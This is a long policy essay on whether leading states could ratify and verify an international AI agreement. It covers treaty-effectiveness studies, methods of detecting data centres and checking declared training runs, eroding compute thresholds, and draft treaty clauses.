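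Only treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. On average, treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian issues, the sea and security had no measurable effect. Studies associated the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child with an increase in child labour. *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, a summary for policymakers by Poirier and Hoffman, suggests that repressive governments may sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic credit and face few consequences for ignoring them.

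Outside trade and finance, enforcement was the only design feature that the review linked to better results. Enforcement meant specific consequences for breaking the rules, such as a fine or expulsion from a treaty body. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no measurable difference. Treaties negotiated by smaller groups of states also seemed to do better.

A fine for breaking a treaty's rules applies only to states that have joined, unlike the Montreal Protocol's trade ban, which put pressure on countries outside the treaty. Such a fine may discourage some states from joining, and those that do join may be the ones that already intended to comply. Treaties with enforcement could then have better results even if the enforcement itself had little effect.

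The finding on transparency may be compatible with Coe and Vaynman's view that monitoring is essential when rivals cannot otherwise detect cheating. Monitoring could determine whether two rivals conclude a treaty at all, which a comparison of existing treaties would not reveal. The review also covered only treaties with more than two countries, so it left out the INF Treaty and START I, which had some of the strictest inspections ever agreed.

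The study also suggests that ratification may not be the decisive step. It found the largest changes in research that measured a treaty's effects from signature, much smaller effects at ratification and none at entry into force, Hoffman wrote in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*. He thinks that negotiations change behaviour mainly by establishing shared expectations. Some governments may also adjust before they ratify, as the United States did when it began destroying its chemical weapons. Ratifying later still makes the change harder for a future government to reverse.

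### How far ten cases can go

The comparison table has ten cases and six possible causes, counting support and opposition separately. Even if each cause were either present or absent, there would be 64 possible combinations, so most never appear in the table. Several causes also tend to occur together. For example, treaties that cost an industry little usually have that industry's support, so these ten cases can't fully separate the effects of low cost and industry support.

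The cases are not independent. The same senators voted on the chemical convention and the test ban, and the seabed negotiations shaped American suspicion of the Moon Agreement. The cases are also among the best-known disputes, which makes refusal look more common than it is. The pattern about keeping options open comes from these cases, so it needs testing on others.

A few cases can still disprove a sweeping claim, such as the idea that states refuse treaties only because of business lobbying, but we cannot use them to estimate how much each cause matters in general or how likely a particular clause is to get a treaty ratified.

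Evidence about Russia and China is particularly limited because the public record contains little about how their leaders decided. American behaviour may be a poor guide to theirs. *Cooperation by Treaty* (Milewicz and Snidal, 2016) compared how states ratify multilateral treaties. It found that powerful states independent of the United States tend to support these treaties because they can influence the terms, so power alone evidently does not make a state refuse.

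Some refusals also turn out to be long delays. The General Assembly adopted the Genocide Convention in 1948, but the United States did not ratify it until 1988, according to Milewicz and Snidal's list of treaties. Anyone making this comparison in 1987 would have counted it as a refusal.

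## Checking compliance with an AI agreement without exposing secrets

Inspectors could find the largest AI data centres far more easily than a secret biological laboratory, but they would have more trouble working out what was going on inside. A chemical inspector can test a sample for nerve agent, whereas a hall of AI chips looks much the same whether it is training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions.

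Most proposals for verifying an AI treaty concentrate on training, the computation that creates a model, rather than on inference, which is running the finished model. They do so because training the most advanced models takes thousands of specialised chips working together for months. Many proposals set a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which the agreement's rules apply.

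### What an inspector could observe

The biggest AI data centers use too much power to hide. According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), an Anthropic and Amazon site at New Carlisle, Indiana, could draw about 1,037 megawatts in November 2026, more than the average demand of San Diego. Two other American sites were above 800 megawatts.

Cooling equipment reveals smaller sites. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that satellite images are reliable down to about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. A site that size needs cooling towers or large chillers, which look out of place on a small building. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of cooling equipment as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container.

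The 10-megawatt limit comes from a single image classifier, which found every larger site in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may do better, but a government could also make a site harder to find. Electricity records are also imperfect evidence, because paper mills, smelters and cryptocurrency mines draw power around the clock too.

Inspectors could also track the chips. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all the most advanced ones. Three companies make the fast memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print their finest patterns. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect further work would leave about a million unaccounted for. But an inspector who knows who owns a chip may still not know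 where it is.

The best evidence of what the chips did is in the developer's own records: the training code, the data and the copies of the model saved during training. These records are also the most secret, and a country needs the other side's consent to see them, whereas it can study satellite images and chip sales without permission.

### From registered chips to a re-run sample

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, set out a scheme for projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months. For a hypothetical developer with 20,000 chips, it would work roughly like this:

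1. The developer declares its chips and where they are. Inspectors check a random sample, following chips from the factory to their eventual destruction.
2. The developer declares what the chips did. In 90 days they could supply 1.8 million chip-days of work (20,000 × 90). The developer reports that one training run used 1.5 million and that the chips were otherwise idle. It also submits its training records in a protected form.
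3. Inspectors re-run a random sample of the training. They start from one saved copy of the model, run the declared code on the declared data, and check that the result is close to the next saved copy.
4. They test whether the model follows the agreement's rules, for example by measuring how much it would help someone build a biological weapon.
5. They check that the declared work accounts for everything the chips did. If power sensors show that the chips were busy the whole time, 300,000 chip-days are unexplained. That is as much work as 3,300 chips could do in 90 days.
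6. They look for data centres that the developer did not declare.

In the third step, inspectors can re-run a sample of the training run instead of repeating all of it. Suppose they divide the run into 10,000 segments and re-run 100 at random. If the developer falsified 5 percent of the segments, the chance of missing all of them is less than 1 percent (0.95^100). If it falsified only 1 percent, the chance is about 37 percent. Sampling is therefore likely to catch large violations but often misses small ones. A developer might also forge records that pass a re-run, and researchers are still working on tests to detect such forgeries.

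Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to check compliance with an AI agreement. Three use technology: security features built into AI chips, devices that record the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and spying.

If three methods each had a 50 percent chance of catching a violation, and were truly independent, together they would have an 87.5 percent chance. But a cheat would look for the weakest step, and even excellent monitoring of declared chips would not catch a violation in a data centre that inspectors don't know about.

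### What exists in 2026

| Task | Available now | Still research |
|---|---|---|
| Registering chips | Sales records, and few manufacturers to watch | Proof that chips stay where their owners declared them |
| Re-running training | Pilot on one rack of chips | Secure computers that both sides trust, tests for forged records |
| Accounting for all the work | Laboratory tests | Sensors and data recorders for a whole data centre |
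| Protecting secrets | Security features on some commercial chips | Versions that a hostile government could not break |
| Finding hidden sites | Satellites, whistleblowers, intelligence | Reliable detection of small sites |

The engineering firm Amodo's re-running pilot uses a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* also describes a test site run by the start-up Lucid Computing. There, a government-funded team tries to defeat the verification equipment and publishes its findings, including failures.

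*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) reports the newest test of power sensors. Kimpson recorded the current that a chip drew while doing permitted work, then used software to flag anything that looked different. The software caught nearly all the hidden training, including training Kimpson had tried to disguise, and raised few false alarms. But the test used only one chip and a very small model. The method also failed without warning if the chip had secretly been training a model during the original recording, so inspectors would need another way to confirm what the chip was doing at that time.

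*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a data recorder that would capture all the data entering and leaving a group of chips without requiring both sides to trust the same processor. The paper does not address undeclared chips.

### Would inspectors have too many places to check?

American officials rejected biological weapons inspections in 2001 partly because there were too many possible sites. For AI, the number of sites depends on the smallest size that matters. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, including many that do no AI work. That number is manageable, given that chemical weapons inspectors had about 450 sites in their two middle categories in 1998. Above 0.1 megawatts, the estimate rises to between 10,000 and 30,000, close to the number of biological facilities the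 United States said it had.

By this test, training the most advanced models is more like chemical production than biology. But the computing power is less concentrated than one might expect from the giant sites. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* found that 13 large American data centres held only about 15 percent of the world's total. Much of the rest is in smaller data centres that are still easy to find.

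Several developments could make AI more like biology:

- People can copy a model. The weights of the best openly available models take up about a terabyte, as Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, notes. That fits on a portable drive. Training a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few, and a government could not prove that it had deleted every copy.
- Developers can use distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. In an early example, DistilBERT, a small language model kept 97 percent of the original's abilities for 3 percent of the training computation. Larger models may not shrink as well.
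- Developers could spread a training run over many sites, each too small for the rules to cover. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored groups of chips and watching for unusual data traffic between them.
- Training keeps getting cheaper, so smaller sites can produce the same abilities.

The comparison with biology has a limit. A few germs can multiply in ordinary laboratory equipment, but a copied model is useless without chips, and nobody can make advanced chips in a small hidden workshop. If inspectors tracked every new chip from the factory, they would have to search for hidden ones only once, when the agreement began. It would therefore be easier to check an agreement that stopped dangerous models from being trained than one that tried to control copies afterwards.

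### How a fixed threshold loses force

Developers keep finding better methods and data, so reaching the same ability takes less computation each year. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Anson Ho's best guess was that the computation needed falls about tenfold per year, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold.

If an ability takes C operations to train today, and that amount falls by a factor of r each year, it will take C/r^t operations after t years. Suppose a treaty bans training runs above 10^25 operations, and some dangerous ability now takes 10^27. The ban works at first, because the ability needs 100 times more computation than the treaty allows. If r is 10, a developer can legally train the ability after two years. If r is 2, it takes between six and seven years, and if r is 50, about 14 months.

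The data centre needed to train the dangerous model also gets smaller. The table shows how many H100 chips it would take to finish training in 90 days, assuming each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second.

| Years from now | Falls 2× a year | Falls 10× a year | Falls 50× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 320,000 | 320,000 | 320,000 |
| 1 | 160,000 | 32,000 | 6,400 |
| 2 | 80,000 | 3,200 | 130 |
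| 3 | 40,000 | 320 | 3 |

At the middle rate, the number of chips drops below 10,000 after about 18 months. The training run could then escape satellite detection six months before it became legal. Better chips would shrink the site further.

Nobody knows the true rate of algorithmic progress. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) has a central estimate of 6× per year, with a range from 1× to 50×. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study that found 2× to 6×. At the high end, *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* bases its figure on the cheapest model to reach each level of ability. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that wants governments to be able to halt AI development and where Barnett works.

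A treaty might also slow the fall in the computing power needed to reach a given level of AI performance. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that most of the measured efficiency gains between 2017 and 2023 could have come from two changes that help more as training runs get larger. If so, capping the size of training runs would also hold back some of the efficiency gains that weaken the cap. However, the evidence comes from small experiments, and applying it to real models requires a large extrapolation.

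The parties could instead keep lowering the threshold. Koopmanschap and Barten found four proposed agreements that specify a threshold, with bans starting at anywhere from 10^24 to 10^27 operations. The strictest would also monitor any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which brings back the problem of too many sites to monitor. Barnett would restrict research that makes training more efficient. He also suggests regularly interviewing researchers about their work, which many governments would find more intrusive than a power meter.

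Baker and colleagues accept that a fixed limit probably can't hold forever. They see verification as a way to monitor the most advanced models, so governments can understand new abilities and prepare defences before those abilities spread.

### What states and companies would fear to reveal

A developer's most valuable secret is its model weights, because anyone who stole them could use the model without paying to train it. The training code and data would reveal the developer's methods. Governments would also worry about exposing military work, and might refuse to let inspectors into military data centres.

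Locations are less sensitive. The United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapons bases were, and a large data centre is already visible from space.

Managed access let chemical plants cover up equipment during a visit. A data centre could do something similar with a chip feature called Confidential Computing. The developer supplies its model in encrypted form, and the inspectors supply an encrypted test. The chip releases both only to a program that each side has examined beforehand, and only the result comes out. The UK's AI Security Institute has tried a version of this with Anthropic.

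Another option is a "trusted cluster", a small group of computers that the inspectors provide and guard. The developer controls the room around it and checks everything that leaves.

Both methods protect weights by limiting how much information gets out. A one-terabyte model contains 8 trillion bits, while a pass-or-fail result is a single bit. Even after 1,000 tests, the inspectors would have only 1,000 bits, far too few to rebuild the model. But a single bit can still be useful intelligence if it reveals that a rival's model passed a test of hacking skill or that a large training run has begun.

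Monitoring devices create a different worry, because they could contain hidden parts for spying or sabotage. Baker and colleagues suggest that both sides vet simple designs, and that inspectors and hosts take apart a random sample of the devices. Tamper-evident casings would show if anyone had opened a device. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a stronger version, in which a separate processor in a tamper-proof enclosure records what the AI chip does.

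Existing chip security features are probably not good enough for rival governments to rely on. Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in its own and AMD's versions of Confidential Computing and related technology. Design flaws in a chip often can't be fixed after manufacture, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. That is a good reason to develop separate devices that data centres can add to the chips they already have.

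These methods would not work for every kind of AI. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* finds workable approaches in general but predicts severe political obstacles to detailed rules on AI in mobile devices such as weapons. An army, for example, is unlikely to let a rival examine the software in its drones.

### Will better technology be enough?

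In *Proving the Negative*, Mark Daley (2026) starts from Coe and Vaynman's argument that monitoring can reveal too much to a rival, and adds that progress on one part of the problem can make another part worse. For example, AI tools that help inspectors spot cheating could also help them work out secrets from the same data. If the two sides limit what inspectors see, some doubt about compliance remains, which opponents at home can use to demand stricter checks.

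Daley gives the example of the 1963 test-ban talks, when the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year and the United States asked for seven. Each government chose its number by deciding how much doubt it could accept, not by taking a figure from a seismologist. The treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests, the kind that needed inspections.

Daley also argues that verification cannot create a shared interest. A country that expected a permanent advantage from being first would have little reason to warn its rival about a training run.

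Supporters are more optimistic about the technology. Baker and colleagues outlined a plausible answer to every technical challenge they identified, though many of the answers are still only designs. Martin and Kelly argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (2026) that outsiders can verify and audit limits on advanced AI. Amodo, which builds verification equipment and would benefit from more funding, reports that leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government in July 2026 to support such tools.

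*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a joint US-Chinese paper, discusses verification through oversight, technical proof and infrastructure. It cautions that the methods vary in maturity and that governments and companies still need to test them.

The supporters' best answer to Daley is that a program can test a model and report only the result, whereas a human inspector who walks through a chemical plant will remember what they saw. If the hardware can be made secure, checking compliance could conflict less with secrecy for AI than it did for chemical or biological weapons.

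That answer works only for models and chips that a country has declared. To rule out a hidden data centre, inspectors might still need to enter military sites, and encryption can't conceal what they would see there. The supporters' case is therefore stronger for rules on very large, declared training runs than for a complete ban on a dangerous ability. Daley's own test case is one of these easier agreements. The United States and China would declare large training runs in advance and let each other monitor them, but neither would have to stop training.

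## Clauses for an AI agreement that leading states could ratify

Inspectors could probably check compliance with rules on very large, declared training runs, but governments would still have to agree on the terms and ratify them. Researchers have proposed several sets of terms, though no leading AI state has adopted any. The proposals show which choices negotiators would face and where ratification might fail.

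### Three proposals

The most detailed and demanding text is MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Its 15 articles are meant to stop anyone from building AI substantially smarter than humans at all mental tasks until it can be done safely. Scher and colleagues think that could take decades.

The draft agreement would ban any training run above 10^24 operations. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024, took about three times that much, so companies could not legally repeat some of their past training runs. A developer would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations. Owners would have to keep any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s in a monitored facility. Governments would also restrict research into better training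 methods and chips.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a milder "conditional" treaty. Government AI safety institutes would audit models above a compute threshold during training, and developers would have to pause only if the institutes found an unacceptable risk. The treaty would cover military as well as civilian models.

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) focuses on how limits should end. It assumes that China and the NATO countries have accepted a cap on training computation.

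| | MIRI draft | Conditional treaty | Finke's terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main rule | Ban above 10^24 operations, approval needed above 10^22 | Audits above a threshold, with a pause if the risk is unacceptable | Cap on training computation, level left open |
| Who must join | United States and China first, then as many states as possible | United States and China among others | NATO members and China |
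| Who decides | United States and China by consensus | AI safety institutes | A new organisation proposes and the parties agree |
| How rules change | A technical body proposes changes, which either founder can veto | The institutes revise the threshold | Parties agree within five years on conditions for raising the cap |
| How a party leaves | 12 months' notice, and it must give up or disable its large chip clusters | No terms | 4 months' notice |
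| Duration | Unlimited | No terms | 5 years, with a possible 2-year extension |
| Entry into force | No terms | No terms | No terms |

The MIRI draft protects its two founders, the United States and China, well. Both must consent to an inspection of a suspected secret site, so either could veto an inspection on its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, stopping such an inspection requires a three-quarters vote of the executive council.

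Another version, MIRI's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, has a council of 15 states that could order inspections by majority vote. The United States and China would each have one of the 15 votes. They would find the two-state version much easier to accept, but it would be less useful if either of them cheated.

Both versions also let a party sabotage or bomb a facility if it has credible evidence that the facility is being used to develop superintelligence, normally after trying sanctions and diplomacy. The other parties promise not to retaliate. Scher and colleagues included this article because they think an open threat deters better than an implied one. But it is hard to imagine the US Senate agreeing in advance that China could attack a data centre in the United States, or China's legislature agreeing to the reverse.

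### A rule now or a promise of rules later

The Moon Agreement provided for a mining regime without setting its terms. The closest equivalent for AI would be a framework convention, which begins with broad duties and leaves the details to later protocols. Scholefield and colleagues describe a suggestion by researchers José Jaime Villalobos and Matthijs Maas to list the planned protocols at the start, with a timetable for negotiating them. Governments would then know which subjects the protocols would cover, but not what each protocol would require of them.

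Such a promise does not always deter the United States. In 1986 it ratified the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer, which required little more than research and cooperation, and the Montreal Protocol followed a year later. The Vienna Convention left open what kind of protocol might follow, whereas the Moon Agreement had already made sharing the benefits an aim of its future regime.

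Finke would reverse the usual order by applying the cap at once and giving the parties up to five years to agree on the conditions for raising it. Each government would know from the start what it was giving up, but not when the cap might be raised. The five-year term limits that uncertainty. If the parties could not agree on conditions, they could extend the cap for two years or let it end.

This makes the cap easier to ratify but also easier to escape. A government that wanted to resume training could reject every proposed condition, refuse an extension and wait for the cap to expire. Finke also warns that companies could spend the last years of the term preparing for a burst of development afterward.

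### Thresholds that can move

A fixed threshold becomes weaker as training methods improve, so most proposals let someone lower it. The treaty proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed would start regulation at thresholds from 10^21 to 10^25 operations, a ten-thousandfold range. Because there is so little agreement on the right number, governments would care a great deal about who could change it.

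In the MIRI draft, the head of the technical body can change a threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after 30 days unless both founders approve it. Under the conditional treaty, the AI safety institutes would decide. Those institutes depend on their governments, and their priorities can shift. In 2025, Britain and the United States both removed the word "safety" from their institutes' names.

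Senators might object to either arrangement as a transfer of power, but they have accepted something similar before. Under the 1987 text of the Montreal Protocol, two thirds of the parties could tighten the limits on chemicals already listed and bind every party to the change, provided those voting for it accounted for at least half of the parties' total consumption. The United States consumed so much of these chemicals that other countries would have had trouble outvoting it.

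Negotiators could also write future reductions into the treaty. Suppose the limit starts at 10^26 operations and falls by two-thirds each year, matching the threefold annual improvement in training methods that Scher and colleagues use. After three years it would be about 3.7 × 10^24. Senators would know what they were approving. But if training methods improved tenfold a year, a run at the legal limit would by then achieve as much as a run 37 times the original limit would have at the start (10³/3³). The treaty would therefore need a way to correct the schedule, and requiring both founders to agree to any correction would probably be easiest to ratify.

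### Two founding states or many

Each additional founding country is another government that can delay the talks. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if both countries stopped, the next might need a couple of years. On those estimates, the two could begin alone but would have to bring in other countries fairly soon.

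An agreement between two states can take effect when both have ratified it, so neither is bound first. This would also satisfy senators who want a rival to ratify before the United States does, as some did in 1997. Each state could still block the agreement, but neither would want to be bound without the other. The test ban treaty, by contrast, gave a veto to all 44 states on its list, including countries whose ratification mattered far less.

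It would be risky to let the agreement take effect after a set number of ratifications, because, like the Council of Europe's AI convention, it could then do so without the United States or China. A rule based on shares of computing power, like the Montreal Protocol's rule on consumption, could also leave one of them out. If the United States had 70 percent of the world's AI computing power, a two-thirds requirement could be met without China. It would be simpler to name both countries and require each to ratify.

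Countries that join later might find the terms unattractive. Under MIRI's two-state draft, amendments take effect as soon as the Executive Council agrees, so France or India could be bound by a change it had no vote on. Reagan objected to the same thing in the original seabed rules. MIRI's other version lets any party block an amendment, which would make the treaty very hard to update if it had 150 members.

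Finke's group would have 33 members, all of whom would normally have to agree on the conditions for raising the cap. It would still leave out Taiwan, South Korea and Japan, which are important to producing advanced chips. Finke suggests that if unanimous agreement looked too unlikely, approval from a few chosen parties could be enough.

### How hard it should be to leave

Most arms control treaties let a party withdraw if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests. Usually only the notice period varies. It is 90 days in the Chemical Weapons Convention and six months in the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty.

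Finke recommends a four-month notice period for AI agreements because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long. If a country outside the agreement began building one, the parties would need to be free to respond before it was finished. Four months is fairly short, since only about 28 percent of the notice periods in a study of 86 international agreements were shorter.

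The same reasoning could support a longer notice period. If China gave notice and started building data centres, which a cap on training does not forbid, the United States would need enough time to build its own before China could legally begin a large training run. Four months is enough only for a country that can match the record construction time. Finke puts the fastest planned data centre of a gigawatt or more at 12 months, the same as the notice period in the MIRI draft.

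The MIRI draft goes much further by requiring a departing state to hand over its large chip clusters or permanently disable them. Scher and colleagues say they did not readily find a precedent for this. The rule is meant to stop a state from using the agreement to build up its strength and then leaving. But to withdraw, a future American president would have to shut down most of the country's AI industry, and senators would notice that before voting. In 1999 the directors of the nuclear weapons laboratories made the option to withdraw one of their conditions for accepting a halt to testing.

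It would also be difficult to enforce. A government determined to leave could keep its chips, and the remaining parties would have to choose between sanctions, an attack and doing nothing. Requiring a year's notice, during which the departing state still had to report its training runs, would give less protection on paper, but states would be more likely to ratify it.

### Chips and shared benefits as rewards

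The MIRI draft restricts trade with non-parties, as the Montreal Protocol did. Parties would normally refuse to sell AI chips to countries outside the agreement and approve sales to each other. This would give countries without their own chip industry a strong reason to join.

If China joined, the clause would also generally allow American companies to sell it advanced chips, which the United States now restricts. China has wanted this for years, and American chipmakers might lobby for ratification. But many senators support the restrictions and would see the clause as a reason to vote no. To limit the damage, the draft requires the two founders, the United States and China, to both approve any sale of chip-making equipment, so the United States could still block sales to China.

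China might value chip access less as its own industry improves. Exclusion would hurt the United States even less, since American companies design most of the world's AI chips. As in Barrett's model, a trade penalty would probably do more to bring in smaller countries than to persuade China or the United States, the two countries that matter most.

Much more money is also at stake than with the ozone treaty. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) contrasts a CFC market of about $10 billion with Nvidia's stock market value of $4 trillion. Sales and stock market value measure different things, and Scher's rough guess is that the AI industry is 30 times larger than the CFC industry was. Few AI companies could make up for lost sales with a substitute, as DuPont did.

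Scholefield and colleagues consider trade and shared benefits the most promising incentives. An open-ended promise to share benefits would repeat the problem with the Moon Agreement. A fixed offer, such as a stated amount of computing time for hospitals and universities in member countries, would let each government calculate the cost before signing.

### Treaty, executive agreement or political commitment

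The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran shows the attraction and the danger of avoiding the Senate. That March, during the negotiations, 47 Republican senators warned Iran's leaders in an open letter that the next president could revoke the deal "with the stroke of a pen". Thirty-four senators could have blocked a treaty. The Obama administration instead concluded the deal in July as a set of unsigned political commitments.

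Congress had passed a law giving itself the chance to reject the Iran nuclear deal. In September 2015, 42 Democratic senators blocked a final vote on rejecting it, so the deal survived with 25 fewer supporters than a treaty needs. President Trump withdrew the United States in May 2018, although international inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to its nuclear limits. Iran began exceeding those limits the following year.

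A president can withdraw from a treaty even if the Senate has approved it. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 and the INF Treaty in 2019, both times without a Senate vote. But both treaties required six months' notice. They had also needed support from both parties to pass, which makes a later president more likely to want to keep an agreement. Chinese leaders know this history and would probably offer less in return for a promise that might last only until the next American president takes office in January 2029.

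An intermediate form is an executive agreement that Congress approves by ordinary majorities in both houses. The United States accepted its first limits on nuclear missiles this way in 1972. Opponents can usually delay such a measure unless 60 senators vote to end debate, but 60 votes are easier to get than the two-thirds majority a treaty requires.

A US president who tried to conclude an AI agreement alone could face legal objections. The Arms Control and Disarmament Act of 1961 requires a treaty or an act of Congress for any militarily significant limit on American forces or weapons, and the Senate declared in 1997 that it wanted to consider such limits only as treaties. A cap on training AI models might count as such a limit if the armed forces depended on those models, but a duty to exchange information probably would not.

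### One duty drafted three ways

Suppose two governments want notice of each other's largest training runs, those above 10^26 operations. Under the previous section's assumptions, such a run would use about 32,000 H100 chips for 90 days, so satellites could probably find the site. The three hypothetical clauses below borrow their structure from earlier treaties.

Here is a version modelled on the Moon Agreement:

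> Large training runs are a common concern of humanity. The parties shall establish a system for giving notice of them when superintelligence is about to become feasible. The system's purposes shall include sharing the benefits of AI equitably.

Washington would probably reject this clause. The second sentence does not specify what a notice must contain, and the third could lead to claims on American companies' models or profits. The parties would also argue about when superintelligence was "about to become feasible", since a company close to building it would have good reason to deny being close. Beijing could sign more easily because the clause fits its public position and requires nothing yet. It might object later, once other countries proposed a system that gave them access to Chinese data centres.

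The next version follows the test ban:

> Each party shall give notice of every training run, whatever its size, for an unlimited period. This treaty shall enter into force when the 20 states with the most AI computing power have ratified it. Inspections may begin after the treaty enters into force.

"Whatever its size" would include a student's project on a single chip. Nobody could check projects that small, and senators would argue, as they did in 1999 about the test ban, that the United States would obey a rule that others could break in secret. No government would have to send a notice until all 20 states had ratified, so any one of them could hold up the treaty. Beijing might sign it, promise to ratify and then wait for Washington, as it has done with the test ban.

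A version based on the Chemical Weapons Convention would be more precise:

> Each party shall declare any training run above 10^26 operations at least 30 days before it starts, giving its location, expected length and number of chips. Inspectors may check the declaration under managed access. A party may demand an inspection of any other site unless three quarters of the council vote against it. Parties shall not sell AI chips to states outside this agreement.

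Governments would know what they had to report and could protect secrets during a visit. Beijing would probably reject the third sentence because it could bring foreign inspectors into military sites. Washington would have similar worries, and the Senate might approve the clause only with limits on inspections like those of 1997. If China followed the American example and passed a law allowing its president to refuse inspections on security grounds, neither side could investigate a hidden site.

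The version with the best chance would keep only the first sentence of this last clause. The United States and China could agree to it for five years and check compliance with their own satellites. Missile-launch notification agreements are close precedents. In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give each other at least 24 hours' notice of long-range launches, in an executive agreement that took effect the day they signed it. China made a similar agreement with Russia in 2009. Scher and colleagues also include advance notice of major training runs in the second stage of a possible path towards their full agreement.

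The new talks between the U.S. and China may also provide a suitable forum. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House expected them to begin by November.

Even this clause could fail. Chinese officials might fear that American export officials would use the notices to locate China's best chips. American opponents could argue that China would report its civilian runs and conceal its military ones. But because the agreement would not stop anyone from training, a government that suspected others of cheating would have lost little by joining.

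### Does drafting matter if domestic politics decides?

One objection to drafting such clauses is that governments accept or refuse treaties for political reasons, regardless of the clauses. The Alva Myrdal Centre team found no link between design features and ratification, and the US Senate has still not approved the Law of the Sea Convention, even though negotiators rewrote it largely to meet American complaints.

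Clauses help determine who supports a treaty. Trade limits helped win over chemical companies in 1997, and the rewritten seabed rules won over Germany and Britain. A badly chosen clause can also give opponents their best argument, as "common heritage" did in 1980.

The objection is right that good drafting cannot make a president want the treaty. Senator Bernie Sanders has urged President Trump to negotiate an AI treaty with China, citing Reagan's nuclear agreement with Mikhail Gorbachev, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders Urges 'Great Deal Maker' Trump to Forge 'Comprehensive' AI Treaty* (2026). The Senate approved that agreement, the INF Treaty, by 93 votes to 5. Its inspections were unusually strict, but it helped that Reagan, who had a record of hostility to the Soviet Union, was asking Republicans to accept them. The same treaty might have failed under a president they distrusted.

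### Would an agreement weak enough to ratify do any good?

The political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom raised a more serious objection in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996). They argued that states often comply with treaties because the treaties require little more than the states would have done anyway. They measured a treaty's "depth" by how far it changes what states would otherwise have done. Deeper treaties usually give states more to gain by cheating, so they need stronger enforcement.

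To compare a strict treaty with a notification agreement using invented numbers, suppose the United States and China each have an independent 10 percent chance of causing an AI disaster. The chance of at least one disaster is then 19 percent (1 − 0.9²). A strict treaty that cut each country's chance to 1 percent would lower the total to about 2 percent, a reduction of 17 percentage points. A notification agreement that cut each country's chance to 9 percent would lower the total to about 17 percent, a reduction of just under 2 points.

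If the weak agreement has a 60 percent chance of ratification, its expected gain is about 1.1 points. The strict treaty has a higher expected gain if its chance of ratification is above roughly 6 percent. So a strict treaty can be worth attempting even if it will probably fail, and a weak one needs some further justification.

The usual justification for a weak agreement is that it leads to a stronger one. This happened with the ozone treaties within three years. But after governments banned most nuclear tests in 1963, they took another 33 years to agree to ban the rest. By then the major powers had carried out well over a thousand tests underground. The 1988 missile notification agreement did not limit missiles. A weak agreement can also reduce public pressure for a stronger one.

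MIRI advises against taking smaller steps first because it thinks there may not be time. Scher and colleagues accept that governments are not ready for the full agreement and describe a gradual path as one possibility. The two positions differ less if governments use the early stages to build what a strict treaty would need, such as registers of chips and tested monitoring equipment. Notices alone would give governments practice at exchanging information but little else.

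Strict terms might also become easier to accept. Scher points out that a nuclear weapon gives its owner an advantage, whereas an uncontrollable superintelligence would threaten the country that built it. A government that believed this would have much less to gain from cheating. But governments do not yet agree on the danger, and a treaty could not rely on a belief that only one side held.

### The case against seeking a treaty

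Some people think governments should not pursue such a treaty. The Trump administration objects to general international rules for AI companies. Others think a treaty would take too long and would rather build on voluntary standards and existing organisations. There is also a case for spending the effort instead on defences against AI-assisted attacks, which would help even if another country ignored the rules.

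Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their strict treaty would mean giving up useful AI abilities and the American lead, impose losses on industry and risk exposing secrets. It would also give governments new powers over citizens. Officials could interview AI researchers, track where they worked and punish them for prohibited research. Scher and colleagues reply that a few people in control of a superintelligence would be a greater threat to freedom, and that defences against new weapons may not arrive in time.

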